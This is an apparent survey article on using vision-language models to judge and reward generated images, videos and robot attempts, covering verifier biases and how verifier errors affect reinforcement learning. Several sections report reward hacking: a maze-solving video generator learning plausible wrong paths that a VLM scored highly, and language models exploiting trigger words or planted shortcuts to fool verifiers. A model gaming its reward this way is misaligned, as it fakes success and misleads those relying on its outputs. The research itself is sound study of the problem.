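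Asking better questions may help more than using a larger model. When Bhatnagar used Qwen3-VL-8B's separate questions to choose the image and the detector to judge it, the gap to a single image from the trained model fell from 9.6 to 6.4 points. A search that started new images from noise close to that of the best image so far gained only 1.8 points over plain best-of-16, which could be due to chance. *Is It the Agent or the Retry?* (2026) points out that few evaluations of more elaborate systems, in which an agent plans and revises images, include a comparison with repeated sampling under the same verifier and budget. Without that comparison, a better result could be due to the extra attempts rather than the agent's planning.

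Choosing takes little time compared with generating. The 8B verifier takes 0.04 seconds per image and the generator takes 1.75 seconds, so best-of-16 takes about 29 seconds per prompt on one GPU. Using the 38B verifier instead would add about 8% to that time. Selection also keeps more variety than training the generator does, which helps users who want several versions. By one measure of visual difference, 32 images from the base generator for the same prompt amount to 4.3 clearly different ones, compared with 3.1 from the trained generator.

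## Generated video: plausible motion mistaken for success

A video has to get a whole sequence of events right, but VLMs usually judge it from a few sampled frames to save memory and time. *Diffusion-DRF* (2026), which trains a video generator with a VLM's feedback, gives the VLM 10 frames out of 49. If a ball passes through a wall between two of those frames, the VLM gets one frame with the ball in front of the wall and another with the ball behind it, and neither looks wrong.

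The same problem arises in recordings of software agents operating a computer. *OSReward* (2026) tested VLM judges that saw only the last five screenshots of each task. On tasks of more than 16 steps, their accuracy fell from 76% to 57% and their false positive rate rose from 20% to 37%, because the last screenshots did not show whether the earlier steps had worked.

A separate problem is that every frame can look right while the events happen in the wrong order. To isolate this, *IsoVRBench* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of videos that differ in a single respect. One test cuts a generated video into six segments and rearranges them. Another repeats some frames and drops others, which makes smooth motion jerky. Two general VLMs scored each video separately from eight frames, using the expected value over number tokens. The table shows how often they gave the original the higher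 score, which guessing would do half of the time.

| How the worse video was made | GPT-4.1 | Qwen3-VL-8B | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segments rearranged | 58.9% | 57.1% | 100% |
| Frames repeated | 64.7% | 60.8% | 93% |
| Smaller generator, same prompt | 85.5% | 82.6% | 98% |

Using more than four frames helped the VLMs notice jerky motion, by up to 19 percentage points for GPT-4.1, but made both about six points worse at detecting rearranged segments. The comparison with people is somewhat unfair because people saw the two videos together, and stronger VLMs now exist. Still, the VLMs were far behind people at detecting rearranged segments, which no human rater missed.

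### A wrong path through a maze

A generator that trains on such judgments can learn to produce motion that only looks successful. In *Wan-R1*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a video model to solve mazes. Given a picture of a maze, the model generates a video of a ball travelling from the start to the goal. They first trained it on videos of correct solutions. They then trained it further with Flow-GRPO, using eight videos per maze.

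In one version, the reward came from asking Qwen2.5-VL-7B whether the video solved the maze correctly. The generator learned to move the ball smoothly and with apparent purpose along wrong paths, and the VLM gave these videos high scores. The VLM also overlooked damaged images. It gave a perfect 1.0 to one video with visible glitches, which its output described as having "no glitches, noise, or artifacts present."

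The reward that replaced the VLM relies on fixed rules.

1. A tracking program follows the ball and records its path.
2. Another program compares this path, step by step, with the known best path.
3. It also compares the maze in later frames with the maze in the first frame.

The reward is

R = 0.3E + 0.5P + 0.2F

E is 1 if every step is correct and 0 otherwise. P is the share of the path that the ball completes before the first mistake. F is the share of the background that stays the same. Without F, the generator could get a higher reward by removing a wall.

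Suppose the best path has ten steps, the ball takes a wrong turn after six, and 95% of the background stays the same. The reward is 0.3 · 0 + 0.5 · 0.6 + 0.2 · 0.95 = 0.49. If the ball goes wrong at the first step, the reward is only 0.19, however smoothly it moves.

| Reward on regular mazes | Whole path correct | Reached the goal | Path completed before first mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (after learning from solutions) | 33.3% | 76.4% | 60.6% |
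| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 11.1% | 55.6% | 42.4% |
| Rules, whole path only | 58.3% | 75.0% | 79.3% |
| Rules, combined | 61.1% | 75.0% | 78.6% |

Training on the VLM's scores made the generator much worse. The percentages correspond to 24 of 72 test mazes solved before training, 8 after training with the VLM and 44 after training with the combined rules. The team's standard settings include a KL penalty to keep the generator close to its starting point, but this apparently did not prevent the decline.

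Liu and colleagues also argue that a reward for complete solutions alone is too rare to learn from. Their results hardly support this, since the generator trained on that reward solved only two fewer mazes than the one trained on the combined reward. The supervised start probably helped, because the generator already solved a third of the mazes and so earned the reward fairly often. Without that start, it produced no correct paths even when trained on the combined reward.

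The rules also had weaknesses. On mazes with curved paths, the share of fully correct solutions fell from 56.9% to 47.9%. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, that share rose from 4.2% to 30.6%, but the share of the background left unchanged fell from 94.1% to 73.0%. The penalty for altering the puzzle is small, so the generator may have gained some of its reward that way. Rules also require a known solution, which most video requests don't have. The comparison covers only one small VLM, so it doesn't show that a stronger one would fail as badly.

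### Robot attempts imagined by a world model

Robotics researchers also want verdicts on generated video because they use it to supplement real robot attempts, which are slow and require someone to put the objects back each time. A world model, a video model that predicts the results of a robot's actions, can generate many more attempts. In *VLAW*, the policy makes 50 real attempts at each kind of task, such as stacking blocks or scooping peanuts, and the world model trains on the recordings. The policy then makes 500 imagined attempts per task inside the world model. A VLM judges which ones succeeded, and the policy trains on those together with its real successes.

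The team found zero-shot Qwen3-VL-4B too inaccurate as a verifier, so they fine-tuned it on real attempts labelled as successes or failures. The verifier views 16 frames of each attempt. For the 40 hand-labelled attempts, the table compares its plain yes/no answers with the stricter rule, which requires a probability of "yes" above 0.8.

| True outcome | Plain answer: accepted | Plain answer: rejected | Above 0.8: accepted | Above 0.8: rejected |
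|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 15 | 7 | 10 | 12 |
| Failure | 8 | 10 | 2 | 16 |

A plain answer counts a 51% "yes" as a full "yes", while the threshold removes such low-confidence acceptances. Six of the eight false positives were low-confidence, compared with five of the 15 correct acceptances, so the probability gave some indication of which verdicts were wrong. A threshold would not remove a high-confidence false positive, and the perfect score for the glitchy maze video may have been one.

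The threshold lowered the false positive rate from 44% to 11% but raised the false negative rate from 32% to 55%. Overall accuracy barely changed, with 26 correct verdicts instead of 25, but a smaller share of the accepted attempts were failures. If the same proportions held for 500 imagined attempts, the plain answer would accept about 290, including 100 failures, and the threshold would accept 150, including 25 failures.

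That trade suits this kind of training because the policy imitates whatever the verifier accepts. A false positive teaches it a failed action, while a false negative only discards a video that the world model can easily replace. Huang and colleagues made a similar trade with BiMI's threshold for game agents. But the successes the verifier accepts may not be typical. If it gives lower scores to successful videos with transparent scoops or untidy stacks, the policy will train on few of them.

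A threshold can also be too strict. *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026) trained a small video classifier, not a VLM, on ten demonstrations per set of tasks. At a threshold of 0.9, the classifier accepted almost none of the policy's attempts, so the researchers lowered the threshold to 0.5.

When a world model generates the video of an attempt, the video itself can also be wrong. A world model trained mostly on successful demonstrations tends to show the robot succeeding, so a verifier that correctly reports what the video shows will reward an action that would fail in reality. *VLAW* replayed the recorded actions from 50 real interactions, 20 of which had failed. The world model trained only on expert demonstrations showed 11 of the 20 failures as successes. After it was also trained on the policy's own attempts, it showed only one as a success.

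Over two rounds, the policy's average success rate on the real robot rose from 46.0% to 86.8%. A policy trained only on its real successes reached 75.2%, so the imagined attempts added nearly 12 points. The team didn't train a policy on the plain yes/no answers, so we don't know how much of this gain came from the threshold.

### Better videos according to people

VLM feedback can also improve ordinary text-to-video generators. An early example is *Improving Dynamic Object Interactions in Text-to-Video Generation with AI Feedback* (Furuta, Zen and colleagues, 2024), which used prompts about handling objects, such as taking a pen out of a box. Generators often produced still scenes or impossible movements for these prompts. The study's generator made 128 videos for each of 120 prompts, and Gemini-1.5-Pro accepted or rejected each video.

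They compared two ways of learning from these verdicts. Reward-weighted regression (RWR) multiplies the usual training loss by the reward, so with rewards of 0 and 1 the generator trains only on the accepted videos. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of videos, making the accepted one more likely and the rejected one less likely relative to the original generator.

| Generator | Accepted by Gemini | Accepted by people | Accepted by people, new prompts only |
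|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 52.7% | 19.4% | 18.1% |
| RWR | 56.4% | 31.1% | 23.4% |
| DPO | 56.2% | 34.1% | 28.1% |

Gemini was far too lenient. If people judged the same videos, they rejected at least 63% of the original generator's videos that Gemini accepted. Yet Gemini's feedback worked better than the other rewards tested, including CLIP's score and a measure of how much the picture moves. The best of these other rewards raised human acceptance to 26.2%.

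A lenient verifier can still help if good videos are more common among those it accepts than in the full set. Suppose 20 of 100 videos are good, and the verifier accepts 53 videos, including 16 of the good ones. Good videos then make up about 30% of the training set instead of 20%. The generator also had little chance to exploit Gemini's errors, because all the training videos came from the original generator. In Wan-R1, by contrast, the generator kept making new videos for the VLM to score, so training could push it further towards whatever the VLM overrated.

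*Diffusion-DRF* also produces new videos throughout training, and it sends gradients from the VLM back into the generator, as NP-Edit does for images. It asks an unmodified Qwen2.5-VL-7B whether each video matches the prompt, obeys physics and looks good. For physics and appearance, the VLM also sees a real video with the same caption. The generator learns to make videos that raise the probability of the VLM giving reference answers, which include explanations of about 50 tokens and not just "yes".

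Sixteen people compared the trained generator's videos with the original generator's for 200 prompts, judging only how well the videos matched the prompts. They preferred the trained generator in 29% of comparisons and the original in 17%, and saw no difference in 54%, which is a real but small improvement.

Each type of question seems to limit the harm from training on the others. The original generator scored 52.99 on VBench-2.0, a set of automatic tests of generated video. Training on any one type of question lowered the score to between 51.81 and 52.45, while training on all three together raised it to 55.38. Without matching real videos to compare against, the gain was no larger than the variation between runs. Training still collapsed after about 3,000 steps, so the extra questions only delayed the failure.

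More recent work uses stronger VLMs. In *VideoGen-Agent* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro supplied part of the reward for an agent that plans a video and calls tools to make it. In 88% of judgments, people preferred one version of the agent to the generator it uses. This doesn't show how much the VLM's feedback contributed, because the agent adds tools and planning as well as training. Gemini's preferences matched the human majority on 92% of 600 pairs of videos, with the lowest agreement on videos about procedures. For a similar agent, *Loupe* (2026) reports agreement on 87.7% of 300 pairs.

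These rates are high, but they don't show that Gemini would notice a single wrong step. Videos from different systems often differ in many ways at once, and VLMs are fairly good at recognising the better generator. Li and colleagues found that on GenAI-Bench, a common test of this kind, knowing only which generators made the two videos was enough to predict 74.1% of the human preferences.

### Finding the exact fault

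A more demanding test is to ask a VLM what went wrong and when. *Optimising VLM Harnesses to Localise Errors in Generated Videos* (Yadav, Kurian and colleagues, 2026) does this with Spotlight, a benchmark of 600 generated clips in which people marked 1,604 errors, such as a hand that gains a finger. The VLM has to give the time of each error and explain it. A report counts as correct only if its time and explanation both match a human annotation closely enough. Another language model compares the explanations.

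The score, F1, combines precision P, the share of reports that are correct, with recall R, the share of marked errors that the VLM finds:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If a clip has three errors and the VLM reports four, only one of them correctly, its precision is 0.25, its recall is 0.33 and its F1 is 0.29. Few systems scored that high.

| System | F1 on test clips | F1 on clips from a new generator |
|---|---|---|
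| Qwen3.5-9B, plain prompt | 0.141 | 0.125 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, best fixed prompt | 0.173 | 0.140 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, plain prompt | 0.167 | 0.160 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash, plain prompt | 0.200 | 0.191 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, searched harness | 0.234 | 0.213 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, best searched harness | 0.340 | 0.321 |

A harness is the program around a VLM that chooses the frames, sends it questions and combines the answers. Yadav and colleagues had a language model write and revise many harnesses and test them on labelled clips, without changing the VLM. One harness scans the video in 2.5-second windows, uses other vision tools to find sudden changes, and checks suspicious moments at eight frames per second. It returns only its three strongest reports. The best harness scored twice as high as the best fixed prompt, so part of the weakness comes from how people use VLMs.

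Even so, the searched harness with an F1 of 0.234 found only about a third of the marked errors, and four out of five of its reports didn't match any of them. Some of the unmatched reports may describe real faults that the annotators missed or timed differently, so the strict matching rule probably makes the VLMs look somewhat worse than they are. The test also doesn't include the strongest models now available.

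The team also asked Qwen3.5-9B to find impossible events in 400 real clips, which contained none. Depending on the prompt, it reported at least one in 72% to 100% of the clips. A VLM that accepts failed attempts as successes may therefore still report faults in almost every clip when asked to look for them. The harness developed on Spotlight, where nearly every clip has an error, did no better and flagged 99.5% of the real clips. A new search that included real clips and penalised false alarms reduced this to 7.5%, but the resulting harness reported nothing for 17% of the clips that did show something impossible.

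## Audits of consistency: order, wording and shared bias

A VLM asked to look for faults may report them even in real video, so its verdict can depend on the question as well as what it is shown. Some audits measure this by changing a detail that shouldn't affect the answer, such as the order of two images, and counting how often the answer changes. Others compare several VLMs' answers with people's to find errors the VLMs share.

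The findings fall into three kinds:

- A VLM gives different answers to an identical query.
- Its answer changes with the order of the images or the wording of the question.
- Several VLMs make the same error again and again.

None of the five audits below tested a model as strong as GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4 Argon, which ranked robot videos well with D&A, so the newest verifiers may make fewer of the errors the audits found.

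### Repeating an identical query

A VLM that picks each token at random according to its probability can give different answers to the same query. Gemini's accuracy changed little when Luu and colleagues repeated the ratings of robot attempts. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, removes this randomness. Reading the probabilities of "Yes" or of a digit also removes it, unless the VLM first writes out its reasoning.

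Small numerical differences can still change an answer. In *When the Judge Acts*, Seo (2026) had Qwen3-VL-4B choose the best of three or four images for each of 300 prompts, showing each set in three orders. Seo then reran all 900 queries with the model's weights stored less precisely and with different software. The two runs agreed on 94.9% of the choices, so about one choice in twenty was close enough for such differences to change it.

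### The order of the images

Swapping the order of two images changes far more answers than that. In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) compared VLMs with ten professional designers on posters, logos and other designs made by four image generators. Five designers judged each pair on one of nine criteria, such as typography or colour harmony. Six VLMs then judged the same 4,320 pairs, once in each order.

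| VLM | Chose the same position after the swap | Agreed with designers, all pairs | Agreed with designers, same design chosen both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 87% | 50.9% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 78% | 53.0% | 63.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 68% | 53.9% | 61.3% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 55% | 52.5% | 55.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 46% | 53.6% | 56.7% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 44% | 52.8% | 54.6% |

A VLM that judged only the designs would score 0% in the first column, because it would pick the same design in either position. Choosing at random on every query would score 50%. Kimi's 87% shows a strong preference for one position, but the rates of 44% and 46% are not evidence of one. Those two models may have been unable to tell which design was better in many pairs.

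In the middle column, a VLM that chose a different design after the swap counts as half right. By this measure all six VLMs scored close to chance, while a single designer sided with the majority 74% of the time. The larger Qwen models depended less on position but were hardly more accurate. When the smaller Qwen models chose the same design twice, they agreed with the designers more often, probably because the difference was obvious in those pairs.

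Position mattered most for abstract criteria. Qwen3-VL-4B chose the same position in both orders for 90% of pairs when asked about colour harmony, but for only 53% in one of the two sets that asked which design was better overall. Zhu and colleagues tested six open-weight models and no proprietary ones.

Seo's audit shows how position bias affects the image a user receives. It used 300 prompts describing social customs in ten countries, 100 with three images each and 200 with four. If position had no effect, a model would pick the first image 27.8% of the time. Qwen3-VL-4B picked it in 48.8% of calls, and the 8-billion-parameter version in 27.3%. The smaller model's preference remained when Seo replaced the labels A, B, C and D with arbitrary codes, and when the prompt asked for a single choice instead of a full ranking.

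For one prompt, about a Chilean family lunch, the smaller model always picked whichever image came first. People had rated the three images 0, 0.50 and 0.83 out of 1 for how well they matched the prompt, so the user could get the worst or the best one depending only on the order. The next table shows the average rating over all 300 prompts.

| How the image was chosen | Average human rating |
|---|---|
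| At random | 0.730 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, one order | 0.770 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, vote over three orders | 0.795 |
| CLIP | 0.799 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, one order | 0.827 |
| Highest human rating | 0.929 |

CLIP scores each image separately, so order can't affect its scores, and here it beat the 4B VLM. The 8B model beat CLIP, but its choice changed with the order of the images for 43.0% of prompts, compared with 59.7% for the 4B model. A VLM can pick every position equally often on average and still give order-dependent answers, so an audit that counts only how often it picks the first image would miss the problem. Seo did not test larger or proprietary models.

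### Paraphrases and irrelevant pictures

Zhu and colleagues also wrote eight versions of the question for each criterion. The standard deviation of accuracy across versions was 5.4 to 6.5 percentage points, depending on the model. But each pair of designs came with only one version, so some versions may have had easier pairs. With about 60 pairs per version, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of roughly two to five points. Wording therefore probably accounts for only part of the variation. A cleaner test would ask the VLM all eight versions of the question for every pair.

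Omar, Jabarin and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What the Image Shows*, tested how VLMs label text rather than how they judge images, changing one part of the query at a time. Thirteen VLMs read 200 sentences, each containing a phrase such as "kicked the bucket", and used a four-label scale to rate how literally or figuratively the sentence used the phrase. They saw each sentence alone, with a picture of the meaning it used, and with a picture of the opposite meaning. The prompt told them to ignore the picture. In a separate comparison, the researchers kept the picture and deleted that instruction.

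| VLM | Labels changed by a matching picture | Labels changed by a misleading picture | Labels changed by deleting the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10.0% | 9.1% | 7.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 10.9% | 11.8% | 7.9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 20.0% | 18.5% | 7.9% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 42.2% | 39.6% | 29.3% |
| Average of all thirteen | 20.5% | 19.4% | 11.6% |

The matching picture changed about as many labels as the misleading one. When the two pictures led to different labels, only 37% of the differences were in the direction of the meaning shown. The presence of a picture seems to have disturbed the VLMs' answers, and they were evidently not just reading the answer off it.

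The VLMs' accuracy hardly changed. They agreed with the human majority on 54.4% of labels without a picture, 53.7% with a matching picture and 54.7% with a misleading one. About as many labels became right as became wrong, so measuring only accuracy would not have revealed the problem.

The effect was smallest, but still present, in GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, two of the stronger models tested. Omar and colleagues switched off the models' reasoning modes, though reasoning might have helped the models follow the instruction. The researchers also didn't test pictures unrelated to the sentence, or measure how often people would change their own labels. The result gives developers a reason to check whether extra pictures change a verifier's verdicts on images, but it doesn't show how often that happens.

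### Errors that several VLMs share

Two VLMs that give the same verdict may both be right or may share a bias. *Whose Values Are Generated?* (Lyu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) examined these two possibilities with 60 pairs of images. Both images in a pair came from the same prompt, for example a teacher talking with students. Three people and three VLMs (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Muse Spark 1.3) chose the image that more strongly expressed a cultural value, such as equality between teacher and student, or answered "About the same". The VLMs judged each pair in both orders, and a VLM's answer counted only if it was the same both times.

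The audit measures agreement with Cohen's κ (kappa), which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of matching answers, and p_e is the share expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each answer. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. On average, two VLMs gave the same answer for 74% of pairs, with a κ of 0.55. This implies chance agreement of about 42%, since (0.74 − 0.42) / (1 − 0.42) ≈ 0.55.

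| Who is compared | Same answer | κ |
|---|---|---|
| One VLM with another | 74% | 0.55 |
| One person with another | 54% | 0.30 |
| Gemini with the human majority | 50% | 0.30 |
| Muse with the human majority | 37% | 0.14 |
| Luna with the human majority | 37% | 0.12 |
| VLM majority with the human majority | 38% | 0.15 |

The VLMs agreed with one another much more than with people. Most of the gap came from ties, because the VLMs shared a tendency to pick one image where people saw no difference. The human majority answered "About the same" for 30 of the 60 pairs, while the VLM majority did so for only five. In the 30 pairs where the human majority preferred one image, the VLM majority chose the same image 22 times.

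The question was also hard for people, who agreed with one another no more than Gemini agreed with their majority. A κ of 0.30 is therefore weaker evidence against Gemini than it seems. But the higher agreement among the VLMs isn't evidence that their answers were better.

The same VLMs did well on the easier question of whether an image showed any evidence of a value. Their majority vote agreed with the human majority at κ = 0.65 over 720 judgments. People agreed with 187 of the 202 cases where the VLM majority found evidence. But people found evidence in 286 cases, so the VLM majority missed about a third of them. Lyu and colleagues therefore measured only whether a value was present, not its strength.

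### Ratings about as reliable as a person's

The most favourable audit covers more ordinary judgments of image quality. In *ImagenWorld*, Mahdizadeh Sani, Ku and colleagues (2026) collected images from 14 generators and editors for tasks ranging from artworks to charts and screenshots. Three people and one VLM, Gemini-2.5-Flash, rated each image from 1 to 5 on four criteria, and the researchers rescaled the ratings to between 0 and 1. To compare the VLM fairly with people, they correlated each person's ratings with the average of the other two people's, and the VLM's ratings with averages of two people's.

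| Criterion | VLM with people | Person with people | VLM's average rating minus people's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match to the prompt | 0.70 | 0.67 | −0.07 |
| Appearance | 0.62 | 0.55 | −0.01 |
| Logical consistency | 0.57 | 0.50 | −0.05 |
| Freedom from visual defects | 0.59 | 0.64 | +0.06 |
| Overall | 0.72 | 0.68 | −0.02 |

On three of the four criteria, the VLM tracked human ratings slightly better than another person did. This is strong evidence for using the VLM if a developer would otherwise have one person rate each image.

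The exception was visual defects, where the VLM was too lenient on unreadable text, damaged edges and misaligned layouts. The average gap of 0.06 is only about a quarter of a step on the original five-point scale, but the correlation was also lower, so the VLM ranked images less reliably on this criterion.

The overall correlation is also raised by the wide range of generators, because it is easy to rate a good generator's image above a bad one's. For images made from text by GPT-Image-1, the best generator tested, the correlation was only 0.39, while for the other nine it was between 0.70 and 0.81. People also agreed less about GPT-Image-1's images, since nearly all of them were good. This may help explain why VLMs looked so much worse in *TASTE*, where they had to choose between designs that all came from recent generators. Methods such as GRPO also compare images from a single generator,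 so the high overall correlation may overstate how well a VLM can rank them. Mahdizadeh Sani and colleagues tested only this VLM, and newer versions of Gemini may do better.

### What averaging can remove

Averaging several answers is the usual remedy for an inconsistent verifier. How much it helps depends on whether the errors are independent. Suppose that the error of each query has variance σ², and that the errors of any two queries have correlation c. The variance of the average over n queries adds up n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, then divides by n²:

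[nσ² + n(n − 1)cσ²] / n² = σ²[c + (1 − c)/n]

With c = 0.5 and eight queries, the bracketed term is 0.5 + 0.5/8 = 0.5625, so 56% of the variance remains and the standard deviation falls by only a quarter.

| Correlation between errors | Variance left after 2 queries | After 8 queries | With unlimited queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 12.5% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 30% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 56% | 50% |
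| 0.9 | 95% | 91% | 90% |

The last column shows the systematic part of the error, which averaging doesn't remove. Averaging also doesn't remove leniency that is the same for all images, but the formula leaves that out.

A correlation of 0.5 is realistic. Miao and colleagues' figures for one and five written assessments imply roughly that value under the beta-binomial, a standard model of correlated yes/no errors.

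Choosing queries well can help more than adding more of them. If listing an image first raises its score as much as listing it second lowers it, the two errors have a correlation of −1. The formula then gives zero for n = 2, so asking once in each order removes the position bias. This works when the VLM gives scores, but if it only names a winner, and the winner changes with the order, the result is a tie.

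Voting over three orders took Qwen3-VL-4B about three times as long as a single query, and people still rated the images it chose lower than those the 8B model chose in one query.

Combining different VLMs helps only if they make different errors. When judging the strength of cultural values, the majority vote of Lyu and colleagues' three VLMs agreed with people at a κ of 0.15, half of what Gemini achieved alone, because Luna and Muse could outvote it. When judging whether a value was present, the vote reached 0.62, compared with 0.42 for Gemini, 0.60 for Luna and 0.68 for Muse, so the best single model depended on the question.

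Developers can also filter out choices on which repeated queries, or two models, disagree. Seo compared the chosen images with images picked at random from the same sets.

| Choices accepted | Share of prompts | Rating above random, accepted | Rating above random, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B model, same in all three orders | 40% | +0.141 | −0.030 |
| 4B model and CLIP agree | 49% | +0.099 | −0.018 |
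| 4B model and SmolVLM2-2.2B agree | 20% | −0.060 | +0.064 |
| 8B model, same in all three orders | 57% | +0.118 | +0.068 |

For the 4B model, requiring the same choice in every order removed the choices that depended on position. Requiring agreement with CLIP also worked, because CLIP has no position bias. SmolVLM2 made 93% of its choices from the first two positions, so its agreement with the 4B model often came from shared position bias, and filtering by that agreement kept the worse choices. The 8B model's rejected choices were still clearly better than random, so the filter that had helped the 4B model mostly discarded good images.

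## Which judging errors training tolerates, and what regularisation adds

Averaging does not remove a verifier's systematic errors from the reward, and training then optimises the policy against that reward for hundreds or thousands of steps. The harm an error does depends heavily on whether the policy can learn to produce the outputs that the verifier wrongly accepts, so some frequent errors do little harm while some rare ones ruin the policy.

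### When errors depend only on correctness

The standard noise model describes a verifier by its false positive rate, ρ⁺, and its false negative rate, ρ⁻. If the true reward r\* is 1 for right outputs and 0 for wrong ones, then

expected reward = ρ⁺ + (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻) r\*

With 20% false positives and 10% false negatives, wrong outputs earn 0.2 on average and right ones earn 0.9. Training still moves in the right direction because right outputs earn more, but the gap shrinks from 1 to 0.7. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors in language models, calls this gap J. Subtracting the group mean, as GRPO does, removes the false-positive rate ρ⁺ and leaves the true signal multiplied by J. If J is zero, the verdicts contain no information, and if it is negative, training favours wrong outputs.

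GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so how much signal is lost depends on how often the policy succeeds. In a large group where half of the outputs are right, the average advantage of a right output falls from 1.0 with a perfect verifier to 0.7 with the noisy one. If only 10% are right, it falls from 3.0 to 1.4, because false positives among the many wrong outputs widen the spread of rewards. The same error rates therefore weaken the signal more in early training, when fewer outputs are right.

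In this model, errors depend only on correctness, so every wrong output has the same chance of acceptance. Visual errors often break this assumption. For example, a fifth of the wrong edits might show a red van. The verifier that accepts any street with a large red object would accept all of these. If it rejects every other wrong edit and 10% of the correct ones, such as red cars in deep shade, the false positive rate is still 20% and J is still 0.7. But a red van now earns 1.0 and a red car earns 0.9 on average, so the editor earns the most reward by painting vans. As it paints more of them, the false positive rate rises.

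### Random errors mostly slow learning

Several experiments in 2026 compared these kinds of error in language models that do arithmetic or write programs, tasks whose answers researchers can check automatically. None trained a model on images, so applying their results to image and video generators is an inference.

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on 374 short programming problems, each with three tests. The study randomly flipped some test results during training, drawing new errors each time a problem came up. It then scored the model on 90 other problems using the true tests. The error-free run averaged 89.0. When errors flipped all the results for a problem at once, the average stayed within one point of that at error rates up to 20%, was 2.0 points lower at 30%, and dropped substantially at 40%. The one- and two-point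 gaps are smaller than the statistical uncertainty; the interval at 20% allows a loss of up to 2.9 points.

Flipping every reward in a group at once did less harm than errors in individual answers at the same rate. It reverses the sign of every advantage in the group, so at an error rate of 20%, four groups push the policy the right way for every one that pushes it the wrong way, and on average 60% of the signal remains.

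| Source of errors in training | Best score (share of tests passed) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.900 |
| 10% of problems, all results flipped | 0.891 |
| 10% of tests, flipped for every answer in the group | 0.893 |
| 10% of answers, all their results flipped | 0.864 |
| 10% of single results flipped | 0.854 |
| A 30-billion-parameter model as verifier | 0.871 |
| A 4-billion-parameter model as verifier | 0.704 |

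A VLM that misjudges some images in a group but not others is closer to the fourth row than to the second, so the 20% figure probably overstates how much error an image generator would tolerate. The last two rows replace the tests with language models that predict the tests' results. These results come from single runs, and the two verifiers differ in more than their error rates, but the smaller verifier did far more harm than any type of random error did at a 10% rate.

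False positives also do more harm than false negatives at the same J. Gupta and Joshi cite a code-generation experiment with J at 0.3 in which the final score was 16.0 with mostly false negatives and 14.6 with mostly false positives, compared with 20.8 without errors. They also cite a case that the noise model does not account for, in which Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of its rewards were flipped, although the noise model predicts only slower learning at the corresponding J of 0.4.

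### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added systematic errors to an otherwise perfect verifier. They trained two language models to add and subtract decimal numbers. When the verifier made no errors, accuracy rose from about 20% to about 90%. Random errors mostly delayed learning.

Systematic false negatives also caused delays. In an extreme case, the verifier rejected every answer written in English, so almost no correct answer earned a reward at first. One model switched to Chinese and the other inserted repeated words that confused the language detector, after which both learned the arithmetic. By analogy, an image editor whose verifier rejects red cars in shade could learn to brighten its cars, losing some variety but still completing the task. It could not learn removals from a verifier that rejected all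 of them, because no attempt would earn a reward.

Systematic false positives did lasting damage. When the verifier accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% without errors. The model started its answers with the word and still reasoned mostly correctly, but once every answer earned the full reward, it had no differences in reward to learn from. When the accepted word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%. The model wrote code-like text and made up the number the code would print.

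To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues define a trigger's conditional advantage as the average true advantage of the outputs that contain it. If two of four answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of 1 and each wrong one −1. A word that appears in both right answers and one wrong one then has a conditional advantage of (1 + 1 − 1)/3, or about 0.33, while a word that appears only in wrong answers has −1. Frequent triggers tended to cause collapse if their conditional advantage was negative and a plateau if it was positive. Rare triggers with a negative value usually faded before the policy could exploit them.

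Returning the original photograph unchanged would be like the "python" case, because it can't also contain the edit. A colour scheme that raises the verifier's score would be more like "Certainly", because an image can have both that colour scheme and the correct content.

The error rate at the start of training doesn't predict the outcome. When the verifier accepted wrong sums slightly above or below the right one, learning reached a plateau. When it accepted only those above, or only those below, there were fewer false positives at first but the result was worse, probably because this pushed the model towards consistently high or low answers.

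Systematic false positives can also be nearly harmless. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied unintentional errors in a widely used set of programming tests. Each task has about three tests, which let some wrong programs through every time. Zhang trained one copy of a small Qwen model with these tests and another with about 105 tests per task, running each setup five times for 400 steps without a KL penalty.

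The weaker tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points, and about 48% of the wrongly rewarded programs that Zhang examined had confirmed bugs. Yet the model trained with the weaker tests was only 0.20 points behind on new tasks, with an upper bound of 0.75 on the gap. The share of false positives didn't grow, even when Zhang trained for twice as long. The untrained models already made the same mistakes, and the loopholes varied from task to task, so no single habit would have exploited them all. But the models were small and the runs were short, and a larger model might find more general tricks.

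*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) tested the opposite situation, in which the same trick fools the verifier on every prompt. The model had to replace a string of digits according to rules, and the verifier checked only the last two digits. Every prompt included a hint with the right last two digits and wrong ones before them. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the answers, but only 2.2% were correct. The experiment shows how badly training can go, but it doesn't measure how often this happens, because the researchers planted the shortcut and taught it to the model beforehand.

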